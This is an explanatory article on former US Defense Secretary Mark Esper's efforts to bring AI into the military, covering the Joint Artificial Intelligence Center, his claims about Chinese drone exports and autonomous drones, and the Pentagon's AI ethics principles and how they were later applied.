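# Mark Esper on military AI, ethics principles and competition with China

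## Who is Mark Esper, and how did he try to bring AI into the US military?

Mark Esper is a former US Army officer and defence lobbyist who served as US Secretary of Defense from July 2019 to November 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. He ran the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, as it turned from two decades of fighting insurgents to competing with China and Russia. Esper thought artificial intelligence would matter more in that competition than any other technology. He made it his top technology priority and adopted five ethics principles for its military use. Since leaving office, he has worked in venture capital and kept pressing for American leadership in AI.

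Esper entered West Point, the Army's officer academy, at 18. He then served ten years on active duty as an infantry officer and eleven more in the National Guard and Army Reserve, according to *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Mark T. Esper*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2019. He returns most often to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he fought with the 101st Airborne Division, and his later speeches on AI draw heavily on it. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2019 speech, he recalled that the division moved three brigades more than 350 miles in 96 hours and cut off Iraq's Republican Guard. American forces had laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and, for the first time on a large scale, GPS, which Iraq's Soviet equipment could not match.

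Two civilian jobs also shaped his views. Around 2000 he was a Senate staffer while Congress debated China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In 2019 he told senators that events had disproved the argument made at the time that trade would make China more democratic and benign. He later spent six and a half years at Raytheon, one of the largest American arms makers, where he was the top lobbyist. He said the job had taught him that big contractors depend on a fragile chain of small suppliers, and that the best new ideas tend to come from small firms.

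The toughest questioning at his confirmation hearing was about Raytheon. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him to stay out of all decisions about the company while he was secretary, and to promise not to work for any defence contractor for four years afterwards. He declined both requests and said he would follow the existing ethics rules, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination* (2019).

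By then he had spent nearly two years as Secretary of the Army, the civilian head of that service. He became defence secretary quickly and somewhat by accident. James Mattis resigned from the post in December 2018, and his stand-in, Patrick Shanahan, stepped down the following June, according to the Department of Defense's *Esper Would Continue Pentagon Emphasis on Readiness, Partnerships, Reform* (2019). Trump then made Esper acting secretary and, weeks later, his nominee. The Senate confirmed him on 23 July 2019 by 90 votes to 8. Trump dismissed him by tweet on 9 November 2020, six days after the presidential election. The two had fallen out that June, when Esper publicly opposed sending active-duty troops against protesters.

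### Why he ranked AI first

Esper served under a strategy written by others, the National Defense Strategy that Mattis issued in 2018. It made China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern, ahead of North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups, and called for a more lethal force, stronger alliances and reform of the department's business practices. Esper backed all of it. He told senators that the greatest risk facing the country was losing its military edge over China and Russia, and he meant to use new technology to keep that edge.

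At the hearing on 16 July 2019, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked Esper about AI, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) and hypersonics (missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound). The published transcript cuts off part of the reply, but Defense Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Top Technology Priority for SECDEF Nominee Esper* quotes the full sentence: "Different people put different things at number one; for me, it's artificial intelligence." Esper said that whoever mastered AI first would dominate the battlefield for many years. He expected it to let forces think faster and work with more autonomy.

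Four months later, Esper gave a better reason for putting AI first. He ranked directed energy, hypersonics and a few other technologies after it, but said AI would help with those too, both in how commanders used such weapons and in how crews maintained them. An advance in AI could improve lasers, missiles and repair depots together, rather than just one kind of weapon, so it makes sense to rank AI above technologies that look more impressive on their own.

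His other argument, that whoever reaches a technology first will dominate for years, is weaker. He draws it from the Gulf War, but the United States won that war with weapons it had already bought in quantity and trained its troops to use. Being first to a technology does little for an army that cannot get it into its units, which the Pentagon found hard to do.

Esper's written answers contain much less about AI than the hearing would suggest. They have whole sections on space and cyber operations, but AI appears only in a list of ten technologies the department had already marked for investment and in a question about how to write realistic requirements for fast-moving fields. On requirements, Esper advised building prototypes first and writing the specification around what had worked. Asked what stood in the way of the ten technologies, he named the theft of American intellectual property,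 the need for a steady supply of graduates, and the tendency of the Army, Navy and Air Force to each develop their own version of the same thing. He promised to align the services' spending in the budget for fiscal 2021, the year starting in October 2020. He also named 5G networks and biotechnology as deserving money.

Esper told the committee that data scientists and software engineers could earn two or three times a government salary elsewhere, and that the hiring rules were slow and complicated. He wanted a separate personnel system for these specialists, with direct hiring and market wages. In November he went further and said he would probably put people ahead of money.

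As Secretary of the Army, Esper set up an Artificial Intelligence Task Force at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where soldiers, academics and companies would work on the same problems. He spent a day there with the researchers when it opened. When his host at the November event asked for examples of government, universities and industry working well together, he said he wished he had some at hand, then cited the task force and Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation headquarters in Austin, Texas. By September 2020 he could also cite the AI Accelerator, the Air Force's counterpart to the task force, and he described both as prototyping quickly.

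### How he meant to pay for it

Esper wanted the defence budget to grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation. He did not expect that to be enough, so he also sought money from the Pentagon's older programmes. He had tried this in the Army, where staff nicknamed the review sessions "night court".

Esper and General Mark Milley, then the Army's senior officer, reviewed more than 500 programmes one at a time, for 50 to 60 hours in all. For each, they asked whether it still deserved funding, given what the Army was meant to prepare for under the National Defense Strategy. They eliminated, trimmed or delayed about 186. Esper told the committee that this had saved over $30 billion and called it a shift from "the legacy to the future". Legacy systems are older weapons and equipment whose upkeep competes with new technology for money.

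The $30 billion covers the Army's five-year spending plan, so it comes to about $6 billion a year. It also includes delayed programmes, which save money only until they are restarted. Still, it compares well with the Pentagon's ordinary efficiency drive, which had a target of $46 billion over four years. The committee put that drive's verified savings for fiscal 2017 and 2018 at $4.7 billion. The Army probably did better because its two most senior leaders made the decisions themselves, and no committee below them could bargain away a cut.

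Esper promised senators he would bring the same approach to the whole department, and did so within weeks of taking office. His defence-wide review went through the agencies and offices outside the armed services, which handle things like logistics, health care and payroll. It freed about $5.7 billion for fiscal 2021. The review also moved about $2.1 billion of activities from those agencies to the services, which saved nothing in itself.

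The fiscal 2021 request went to Congress in February 2020, and it is the best test of whether the ranking meant anything in dollars:

| Item in the fiscal 2021 request | Approximate sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $841 million | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Project Maven (software that picks out objects in drone footage) and trial projects |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | $290 million | The center alone; already part of the AI figure |
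| Autonomy | $1.7 billion | Vehicles and other machines that work with little human control |
| Hypersonics | $3.2 billion | Development of very fast missiles |

Esper ranked AI first, but it got about a quarter as much money as hypersonics. Even if all of the AI money had come from the savings in his review, it would have used only about a seventh of them. The rest went to nuclear weapons, space, missile defence and other priorities.

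In Esper's defence, software costs less than missiles, and a field short of engineers cannot absorb unlimited money. The budget line for AI also left out a good deal of AI spending. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, found that the department's budgets did not count AI where it was "a small part of a larger platform". A targeting program inside a new aircraft, for instance, would sit in the aircraft's budget. The true total was therefore higher than $841 million, but nobody, including the people in charge of it, could say by how much.

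Congress could also disrupt the plan by failing to pass a budget on time. When that happens, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending at last year's level and forbids new programmes, so an old weapon keeps its funding while a new AI project cannot start. Esper complained about this at his hearing and again in November 2019, when a continuing resolution was in force.

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

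Esper promoted AI mainly through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office he had inherited, whose job was to spread AI across the armed forces. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed in October 2016 that the Pentagon create a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research. On 27 June 2018, Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, signed the memorandum that founded the JAIC, according to GovAI's *JAIC*.

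The JAIC reported to the chief information officer, who oversaw the department's networks and computing. Three people led it during Esper's sixteen months. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, no relation to Patrick, was director until he retired in June 2020. Nand Mulchandani, a former Silicon Valley executive, then served as acting director. Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over in October, less than six weeks before Trump dismissed Esper.

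Esper said in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had more than 200 staff by September 2020. Some of its early work was in predictive maintenance, which uses software to estimate from sensor readings and repair records when a part will fail, so that crews can replace it beforehand. Esper said this reduces breakdowns and keeps more equipment fit to use. During the coronavirus pandemic, the JAIC and private companies built a forecasting tool that helped US Northern Command, which is responsible for North America, manage supply chains and identify the places in greatest need. Other teams used image recognition to help with wildfires and floods. The center also helped put the ethics principles into practice, and it was about to start a six-week course to teach more than 80 of the department's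 buyers how to apply AI and data science.

Its most ambitious project was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared cloud platform. Each unit that wanted an AI tool had to find its own computing power, gather its own data and arrange its own tests. The platform was meant to provide all three in one place, so that units could field tools faster and stop duplicating each other's work, a problem Esper had complained about in his written answers.

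Esper told the September audience that the department had "come a long way" since it set up the JAIC. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2019), an independent RAND study, had been much less positive. Congress had required a study of the Pentagon's position in AI, and the JAIC's director asked RAND for this one in December 2018. It came out a year later, five months into Esper's tenure. The researchers supported having a central office, but they found that the department had "failed to provide the JAIC with visibility, authorities, and resource commitments" (quoted in Breaking Defense), which made it exceedingly hard for the center to succeed.

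Without visibility or authority, the JAIC could not see what AI work the services were doing or tell them to change it, and without a firm commitment of resources, it could not plan years ahead. RAND also found, FedScoop reported, that the Pentagon "lacks baselines and metrics in conjunction with its AI vision". The department had no measurement of where it stood at the start and no agreed way to tell whether things had improved, so it could not show that its AI work was making progress.

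Esper's September speech, nine months after the study, has the same weakness. He gave the size of the staff, the courses and the projects, but not how many breakdowns the maintenance software had prevented or how much better the pandemic tool had forecast shortages than the methods it replaced. His praise may well have been deserved, but readers can't check it from the speech.

Esper's clearest change came in October 2019, when his deputy, David Norquist, named the JAIC's director as the senior official responsible for coordinating the department's AI work. RAND had drafted its report by then but not published it, so this was not a response to public criticism, though the JAIC had commissioned the study and may have known its likely findings. The director gained little power from the new title and still had no control over AI spending across the military. Breaking Defense noted that the center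 could give the services "guidance" but not direction.

RAND identified two possible solutions. One was to give the JAIC legal authority over AI budgets and staff in the services. That required an act of Congress, but Congress had recently been moving power over weapons buying in the opposite direction, from the secretary's office back to the services. The other was to work within existing law and strengthen each service's own AI organisation. A later summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), also recommended five-year plans with baselines and metrics from the JAIC and each service's central AI office, and a review of all the department's AI investments once or twice a year.

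Esper could not have taken the first route alone. In November 2019 he said the Pentagon must "empower the JAIC" to cut through bureaucracy, but he left it under the chief information officer, a layer below the deputy secretary, who settles disputes between the services. The defence act for fiscal 2021 placed the JAIC directly under the deputy secretary and gave its director limited power to buy things. Congress enacted it over Trump's veto in January 2021, less than two months after Esper left office.

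In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Joe Biden, ordered the JAIC to merge with the department's data office and its in-house software team. The new body, the Chief Digital and AI Office, began work in February 2022 and had fully absorbed the JAIC by June, four years after Patrick Shanahan's memorandum.

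## What did Esper say about China's AI and armed drones, and was he right?

Esper set out his main public case for military AI on 5 November 2019, at a conference of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had created to advise on the subject. Most of the speech was about China, and it included two separate claims about drones. The first was right, and the second was accurate only because he worded it carefully. Reporters focused on the claim that China was selling killer robots to the Middle East, which is not quite what he said.

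### The argument of the speech

Esper began with the Gulf War, where he had seen a technological lead decide the outcome in days. He then described a Ukrainian defeat in 2014. On 11 July, Ukrainian battalions gathered about five miles from the Russian border for a final push against Russian-backed forces. They heard Russian drones overhead, cyberattacks hit their command and communications systems, and artillery followed. He said the attack lasted minutes, killed dozens of soldiers, wounded hundreds and destroyed most of the armoured vehicles.

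Neither story involves AI. In Ukraine, artillery caused most of the deaths, and Esper was impressed by how well the Russians had combined it with drones and hacking. He used the two battles to support his prediction that whichever nation harnesses AI first will have a decisive advantage "for many, many years", and concluded, "We have to get there first."

Esper also said that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and believes it can "leapfrog" American weapons by going straight to the next generation. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning. Allen made four trips to China in 2018 to meet officials and executives, and found a belief there that the United States would keep spending heavily on aircraft carriers and stealth planes, because so many businesses and politicians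 depend on them, and would neglect the cheap new systems that threaten such weapons. Allen and Esper both gave the example of low-cost unmanned submarines that could threaten American carriers.

Leapfrogging fits badly with "get there first", though. If a country can jump ahead partly because it is behind, a lead may not last many years. Esper's comparison with the space race has the same problem. He told the audience to "set aside Sputnik" because the United States had largely reached space first with what it needed. But the Soviet Union did launch the first satellite, and the United States overtook it with money and new agencies, which Esper had praised a few minutes earlier. That history supports steady investment more than a race to be first. Esper also said the country would have to maintain any lead it gained.

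Much of what Esper said about China follows Allen's paper closely, including the same quotation from President Xi Jinping and the same description of the submarines. By then Allen was working for Esper, as chief of strategy and communications at the JAIC. The paper was very probably the speech's source, so the speech does not independently confirm it. Nothing Esper said about drones went beyond what Allen had already published or told reporters, though a listener might assume that a defence secretary was drawing on secret intelligence.

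Esper also left out half of the paper, in which Allen reported that China's leaders saw serious weaknesses in the country's top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. In the same 2018 speech that Esper quoted, Xi told senior party officials to pay attention to "our shortcomings".

### Drone exports to the Middle East

Esper's first claim about drones was that the Chinese government was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and was preparing to export stealth drones when they were ready.

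The export figures support him. China delivered 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Five of the 13 buyers were in the Middle East: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The United States delivered five armed drones in 2014–18, all to Britain. In CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which uses SIPRI's database, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt together accounted for 57 per cent of Chinese drone sales through 2018.

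In *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, a report for the news agency AFP, Ehret (2018) cited Chinese media as saying that Iraq's army had used one of these drones, the CH-4, for at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State group. A Chinese state-owned company makes the CH-4, so Esper could fairly call the government the exporter. His claim about stealth drones had weaker support. The same company showed one, the CH-7, at an air show in November 2018, but didn't plan to fly it until late 2019.

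Esper did not say why these countries were buying from China. The United States had restricted exports of its own armed drones, and even Jordan, a close ally, had failed to get them. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* pointed out that American caution had helped create the demand China was meeting. Esper also did not say how large the trade was. Armed drones made up less than 0.4 per cent of the world's arms transfers in 2014–18, by SIPRI's measure.

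People fly these drones by remote control, which is how SIPRI defines the category. The exports show that China had become a major seller of armed drones, but they provide little evidence about its progress in AI.

China has since lost its lead in this market. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier* reports a CNAS count of 69 armed-drone sales by Türkiye, China and the United States since 2018. Türkiye made 65 per cent of them and China 26 per cent, and Türkiye had overtaken China by 2021. CNAS counts deals and SIPRI counts aircraft, so their figures can't be combined into one trend. The CNAS dataset (2024) stops in September 2023, but *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) still placed Türkiye first and China second.

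China still sells armed drones widely, to about 18 countries according to Madhavan (2025) in *The Sky's the Limit*. But its arms exports as a whole have shifted towards Pakistan, which took 61 per cent of them in 2021–25, up from 37 per cent in 2014–18, according to George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*. Based on their regional figures, at most about 3 per cent could have gone to the Middle East, around half the earlier share.

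That may be changing again. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) reported in June that the war had helped China win a growing role in Gulf defence by offering drones that were cheaper, arrived faster and came with fewer restrictions. Low prices and looser rules were already China's main selling points when Esper gave his speech.

### The Blowfish, and what an advertisement can prove

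Esper's second claim was that "Chinese weapons manufacturers are selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. He named no company, product or buyer. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, thought he probably meant something made by Ziyan, a company in Zhuhai, in southern China.

Ziyan's best-known product at the time was the Blowfish A2, a helicopter drone less than two metres long. It weighs up to 38 kilograms at take-off, including a payload of up to 12 kilograms, according to *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Ziyan manager told Ehret that the company could fit an AK-47, a machine gun or whatever else the customer wanted.

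Allen's paper quotes a claim on Ziyan's website that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". The phrase "full autonomy" does not appear in the quoted text and seems to come from Allen, who told The Verge in February 2019 that the drone was advertised as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes".

Ziyan gave a fuller description three months later, in Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019). An operator pushes a button, and up to ten drones take off, avoid one another and fly to their designated target. When ordered to attack, they engage it by themselves. The company added that an operator could easily control them from a distance.

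On this account, a person gives the order to attack and apparently chooses the target. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Ziyan's swarm may not meet that definition, since a cruise missile also flies itself to a target a person has picked. Army Recognition describes a later model, the Blowfish A3, as able to hold formation and avoid collisions after losing the signal from the ground, but that is autonomy in flying, not in choosing targets. The description on Ziyan's website could have meant either kind.

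The evidence of sales is also weak. Allen wrote that Ziyan had sold the A2 to the UAE and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. His paper dates the talks to November 2019, which must be a mistake, because the paper came out nine months earlier and its footnote leads to Ehret's article of November 2018. Ehret reported the sale and the talks from Ziyan's stand at the air show, alongside quotations from the company's manager, and did not cite any buyer as a source.

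In April 2019, Ziyan told Global Times that its combat-ready drones were operating in four unnamed countries. Later that year, Genty-Boudry (2019), in *MAKS 2019*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that a military version of the A3 should be starting its deployment with Emirati forces. A sale to the UAE is plausible, but all of these accounts rely on the company's word. None quotes a buyer or describes a Blowfish choosing and attacking a target by itself.

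An advertisement is especially poor evidence that a drone is autonomous. The seller has a reason to exaggerate, and a buyer at an air show can't see the software. Kania notes that a drone's autonomy is hard to judge from its appearance, since a remotely controlled drone may look just like one that is flying itself. Proving autonomy would require test or combat records showing that no operator had stepped in and how often the drone had picked the right target.

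Breaking Defense noticed that Esper stressed the word "advertised", and took this as a sign that he had some doubts himself. The same article gives good reason not to dismiss Ziyan's claims altogether. Programming a weapon to fire at anything warm and roughly the size of a person is fairly easy, though making it tell a civilian from a soldier is much harder. A drone that fires without human approval also doesn't need a secure radio link. So a crude version of what Ziyan was advertising was probably feasible in 2019, and would have been dangerous because it couldn't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers.

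The coverage obscured most of this. Defense One's article, headlined "SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast", quoted both of Esper's sentences in full, but its opening line combined them, describing the drones going to the Middle East as the ones advertised as autonomous. Kania's otherwise careful paper does the same. The combined version is partly true if Ziyan did sell to the UAE, but the drones that Gulf states were known to have bought in quantity had human pilots.

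In October 2019, a month before the speech, China's delegation to the United Nations called for a binding international agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Chinese companies could still sell drones like the Blowfish because China defined such weapons extremely narrowly. In a 2018 paper, it had limited them to lethal machines that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately, and that teach themselves abilities beyond what people expect. Kania observes that no military seems to want a weapon like that. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought it let China collect praise for supporting a ban that would not cover any weapons.

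Breaking Defense noted that the United States also opposed a broad ban. Kania found no clear evidence that China's military was more eager than others to remove people from decisions about force. Esper was right that Chinese companies were marketing autonomy, but their marketing does not show that China's armed forces had decided to give up human control.

### Surveillance, and the companies that help

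Esper said there was "ample evidence" that China was using AI to tighten its control over its own people, and pointed to the repression of more than a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, without giving a source for the number. Some of the best evidence of the surveillance comes from Chinese officials. Allen quotes a general in the People's Armed Police who boasted in 2018 of using "big data AI" and face recognition in Xinjiang, and who said they had helped stop 1,200 terrorist organisations. The general called the targets terrorists, while Allen described the treatment of the Uyghurs as "extraordinary persecution", but they agreed that China was using the technology.

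Esper then accused "outside firms, or multinational corporations" of "inadvertently or tacitly" supplying the technology or research behind this. He named none of them, which makes the charge hard to test. Allen's paper shows that Chinese AI relied heavily on foreigners. More than half of China's AI research papers had co-authors abroad, and DJI, the world's biggest maker of consumer drones, wrote all its flight software in California. But this is evidence of foreign help for Chinese AI in general. Esper did not try to trace any particular company's chips, code or research to the police systems in Xinjiang, as he would have had to do to show that it had aided the repression there.

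Defense One connected the remark to Google, which had drawn criticism for working with Chinese researchers. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said at the same conference that day that the company had carefully limited its work in China to advertising and open-source software.

### The appeal to reluctant companies

Esper also worried that some companies were reluctant to work on AI with the military. Google was the best-known example. It had worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for analyzing drone footage, but said in 2018 that it would not renew the contract, after thousands of its employees protested. Esper did not mention Google or Maven. He said only that "some in the private sector" had concerns about such work, and that American companies, unlike those in some other countries, were free to choose.

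He then argued that militaries would use AI whatever anyone in the room decided. The question, he said, was whether authoritarian governments would dominate it or whether American companies, the armed forces and their allies would lead. He compared the task to Detroit's conversion to arms production in the Second World War. He also praised the draft ethics principles that his advisers had just published.

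This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that refusing will keep AI out of war, but a weaker one to an engineer who objects to a particular use, such as helping to choose targets for drone strikes, and who might happily work on maintenance or cyber defence. Esper mentioned both of those uses but did not offer them as a compromise. On recruiting, he said the Pentagon could not match private salaries but could offer the chance to "do things that aren't legal in the private sector". The audience laughed, but it was an odd joke to make to an industry worried about what the military would do with its work.

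### What he changed in 2020

Esper returned to these themes twice in the following year. In early 2020, his speech *Global Security Forum*, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, focused on technology theft. In September he spoke at the Pentagon's AI symposium.

| Subject | November 2019 | Early 2020 (prepared remarks) | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone exports to the Middle East | China is already exporting advanced models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
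| Autonomous armed drones | "Advertised as capable of full autonomy" | Not mentioned | "Autonomous drones they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes" |
| Surveillance | Uyghurs | Muslim minorities and pro-democracy demonstrators | Uyghurs and Hong Kong protesters |
| Sale of surveillance technology abroad | Not mentioned | Already happening | Expected in future |
| Foreign companies | Some help China "inadvertently or tacitly" | Some have done so, but many chief executives now see their mistakes | Not mentioned |

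He was less critical of business in early 2020, when he said that many companies were now putting national security first. He was more accurate about surveillance exports early that year than in September. Allen had already described SenseTime, a Chinese company that supplied the government's systems in Xinjiang, as a major exporter of surveillance technology to Latin America, Africa and Asia.

The new wording on drones was a more serious step backwards. In November, Esper had used "advertised" for both the drones' autonomy and their strikes. In September, he stated the autonomy as fact and presented only the strikes as a claim by the drones' makers. But the autonomy was the doubtful part. Nobody doubted that Chinese drones could carry out strikes, since Iraq had been using them for years.

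## What did the ethics principles require, and what became of them?

The five AI ethics principles that Esper adopted in February 2020 are still Pentagon policy. They require the department to take responsibility for the AI it uses, reduce unintended bias, keep good records, test its systems and be able to switch them off, but they don't ban any weapon. By early 2026, most jobs in the office meant to put them into practice were vacant, and the Pentagon had fallen out with a leading AI company that wanted firmer limits.

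### How the board's draft became policy

The Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote the first version of the principles. It held two public listening sessions, three meetings with AI experts, two exercises with defence officials and dozens of interviews. An informal Pentagon working group, which included people from partner countries, met 13 times. The board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, describes a 12-month process. The Department of Defense's announcement of Esper's decision, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives 15 months, perhaps counting from when the Pentagon first asked for the study.

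The board could only advise. Esper adopted its five principles, and the JAIC coordinated the work of applying them across the department. The adopted text differs from the draft throughout, most visibly in changing "should" to "will", making the principles commitments rather than goals.

| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | "DoD personnel" use appropriate judgment "and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
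| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | A defined "domain of use"; testing for safety, security and robustness | Defined "uses"; testing for safety, security and effectiveness |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption; human or automated shutdown | Detect and avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to shut down |

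Many of these changes look like lawyers' edits. The removal of "outcomes" probably matters most, because an officer can now accept responsibility for using a system without accepting it for everything that results. "DoD personnel" arguably leaves out the contractors who write much of the software. A promise to "minimise" bias is easier to keep than a promise to "avoid" it, but also more realistic, since the board itself observed that every AI system has some bias.

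Other edits broadened the principles. The phrase "relevant personnel" can include commanders and operators as well as engineers, and the equitable principle now covers unintended bias whether or not it harms anyone.

### What they would require of one system

Suppose the Pentagon buys software that picks out vehicles in drone footage.

The responsible principle means people are accountable for buying an AI system, fielding it and acting on its output. If the system labels a school bus as a troop carrier and a commander orders a strike, the commander can't blame the software. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems are tools with no legal or moral standing. It also wanted commanders to know enough about how a system behaves to make an informed choice about using it.

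The equitable principle would require staff to look for errors that affect some people or places more than others. For example, software trained mostly on footage from one country might mistake farm trucks in another for military ones. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. It wanted targeting systems to be "appropriately biased" towards enemy fighters and away from civilians. It thought this principle might matter more outside combat, for example in software that recommends people for promotion based on past decisions.

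Traceability is mostly about records. The developers would document where the footage came from, how they labelled it and what they assumed about it. Logs would show who had used the software and why. With these records, an investigator could work out why the software had mislabelled the bus, and a supervisor could notice that someone had begun using a vehicle finder to follow particular people.

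The reliable principle required the department to define what the software was for, such as finding trucks in daylight from a certain height, and to keep testing it for that job as long as it was in service. Using it at night would require new tests. The board warned that the Pentagon's usual methods were not good enough for software that keeps learning after it enters service. It also thought that testing every way several AI systems could interact might be impossible.

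The governable principle would require a way to notice when the software is failing, for example because snow has made the footage unlike its training data, and a way to turn it off. For systems that could start or widen a fight, the board suggested something like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices hit a set limit.

A weapon could satisfy all five principles and still attack without a person approving each strike. The board accepted that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time. The principles also include no penalty and no numerical standard, so they don't specify whether the vehicle software may be wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

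"Appropriate" appears in two of the principles without a definition. The board took the phrase about judgment from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and quoted American diplomats who had argued in 2016 that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. That is a fair defence of a policy that covers everything from personnel records to missiles, but it gives the people who want to use a system considerable freedom to decide how much judgment is enough.

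The board had proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. Its 12 further recommendations included benchmarks for reliability, a ranking of AI uses by risk and a JAIC review of how well the department was applying the principles. Esper's announcement committed the Pentagon only to the principles.

### Why Esper wanted them

Esper argued that American values required the principles and that they would make the United States a more attractive partner than China. In his September 2020 speech, he contrasted them with China's use of AI for surveillance and said they reinforced America's role as "the global security partner of choice".

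Esper also announced several programmes to put the principles into practice. A new Responsible AI Committee brought together leaders from across the Department of Defense to promote AI ethics in their own organisations. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had started a nine-week course, Responsible AI Champions, for staff who directly build and deliver AI, and planned to offer it throughout the department within a year.

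The AI Partnership for Defense, due to start the following week, began with 13 countries, including the United States. Its members first discussed how to build ethics into the development of military AI, and Esper hoped they would later share data and develop systems together. The partnership gives his second reason some support, but its members were already American allies or close partners, so it doesn't show that the principles won over a country that might otherwise have turned to China.

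Esper also said that the United States had become "the first military in the world" to adopt ethical principles for AI. He didn't compare it with any other military, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The ideas had already appeared elsewhere. In May 2019 the United States and 42 other countries had approved general AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the board chose the word "traceable" to match them.

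Critics called the Pentagon's principles "toothless". Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, described them as confidence-building measures. In arms control, these are steps such as announcing military exercises in advance, which reassure other countries without limiting anyone's forces. Both descriptions can be true, since confidence-building measures rarely carry penalties. The principles can still fail if they change nothing inside the Pentagon or reassure nobody outside it.

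### What the Pentagon did with them

The principles remained in place after the change of president. On 26 May 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them almost word for word in a memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021) and applied them to all the department's AI, including autonomous systems. She also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the armed services and the main Pentagon offices, and gave it 150 days to produce a final plan. The plan, published in 2022, contained 64 tasks.

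The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the results on 14 October 2026. By that April, the department had still not completed 29 of the 64 tasks (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In February the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other work, including guidance on generative AI.

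The gap made it difficult for the Air Force, which was setting up its own oversight of AI at the time, to learn what other parts of the department were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six priorities Hicks had set for carrying out the principles. Three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the AI produced. The policy is supposed to cover every system, so four is a poor result, though ten is a small sample given that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

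The principles did lead to some work, since the department finished 35 tasks that it might never have started without them. But it is fair to call their enforcement "toothless", because nothing in the principles obliged anyone to revive the council when it stopped meeting. The lapse began before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his appointees are not solely to blame.

### Hegseth's strategy

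Pete Hegseth, defence secretary in Trump's second term, had very different priorities. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued his AI strategy, a six-page memorandum in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system may not behave as its users intend. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

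A section on "Responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and told the department to use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

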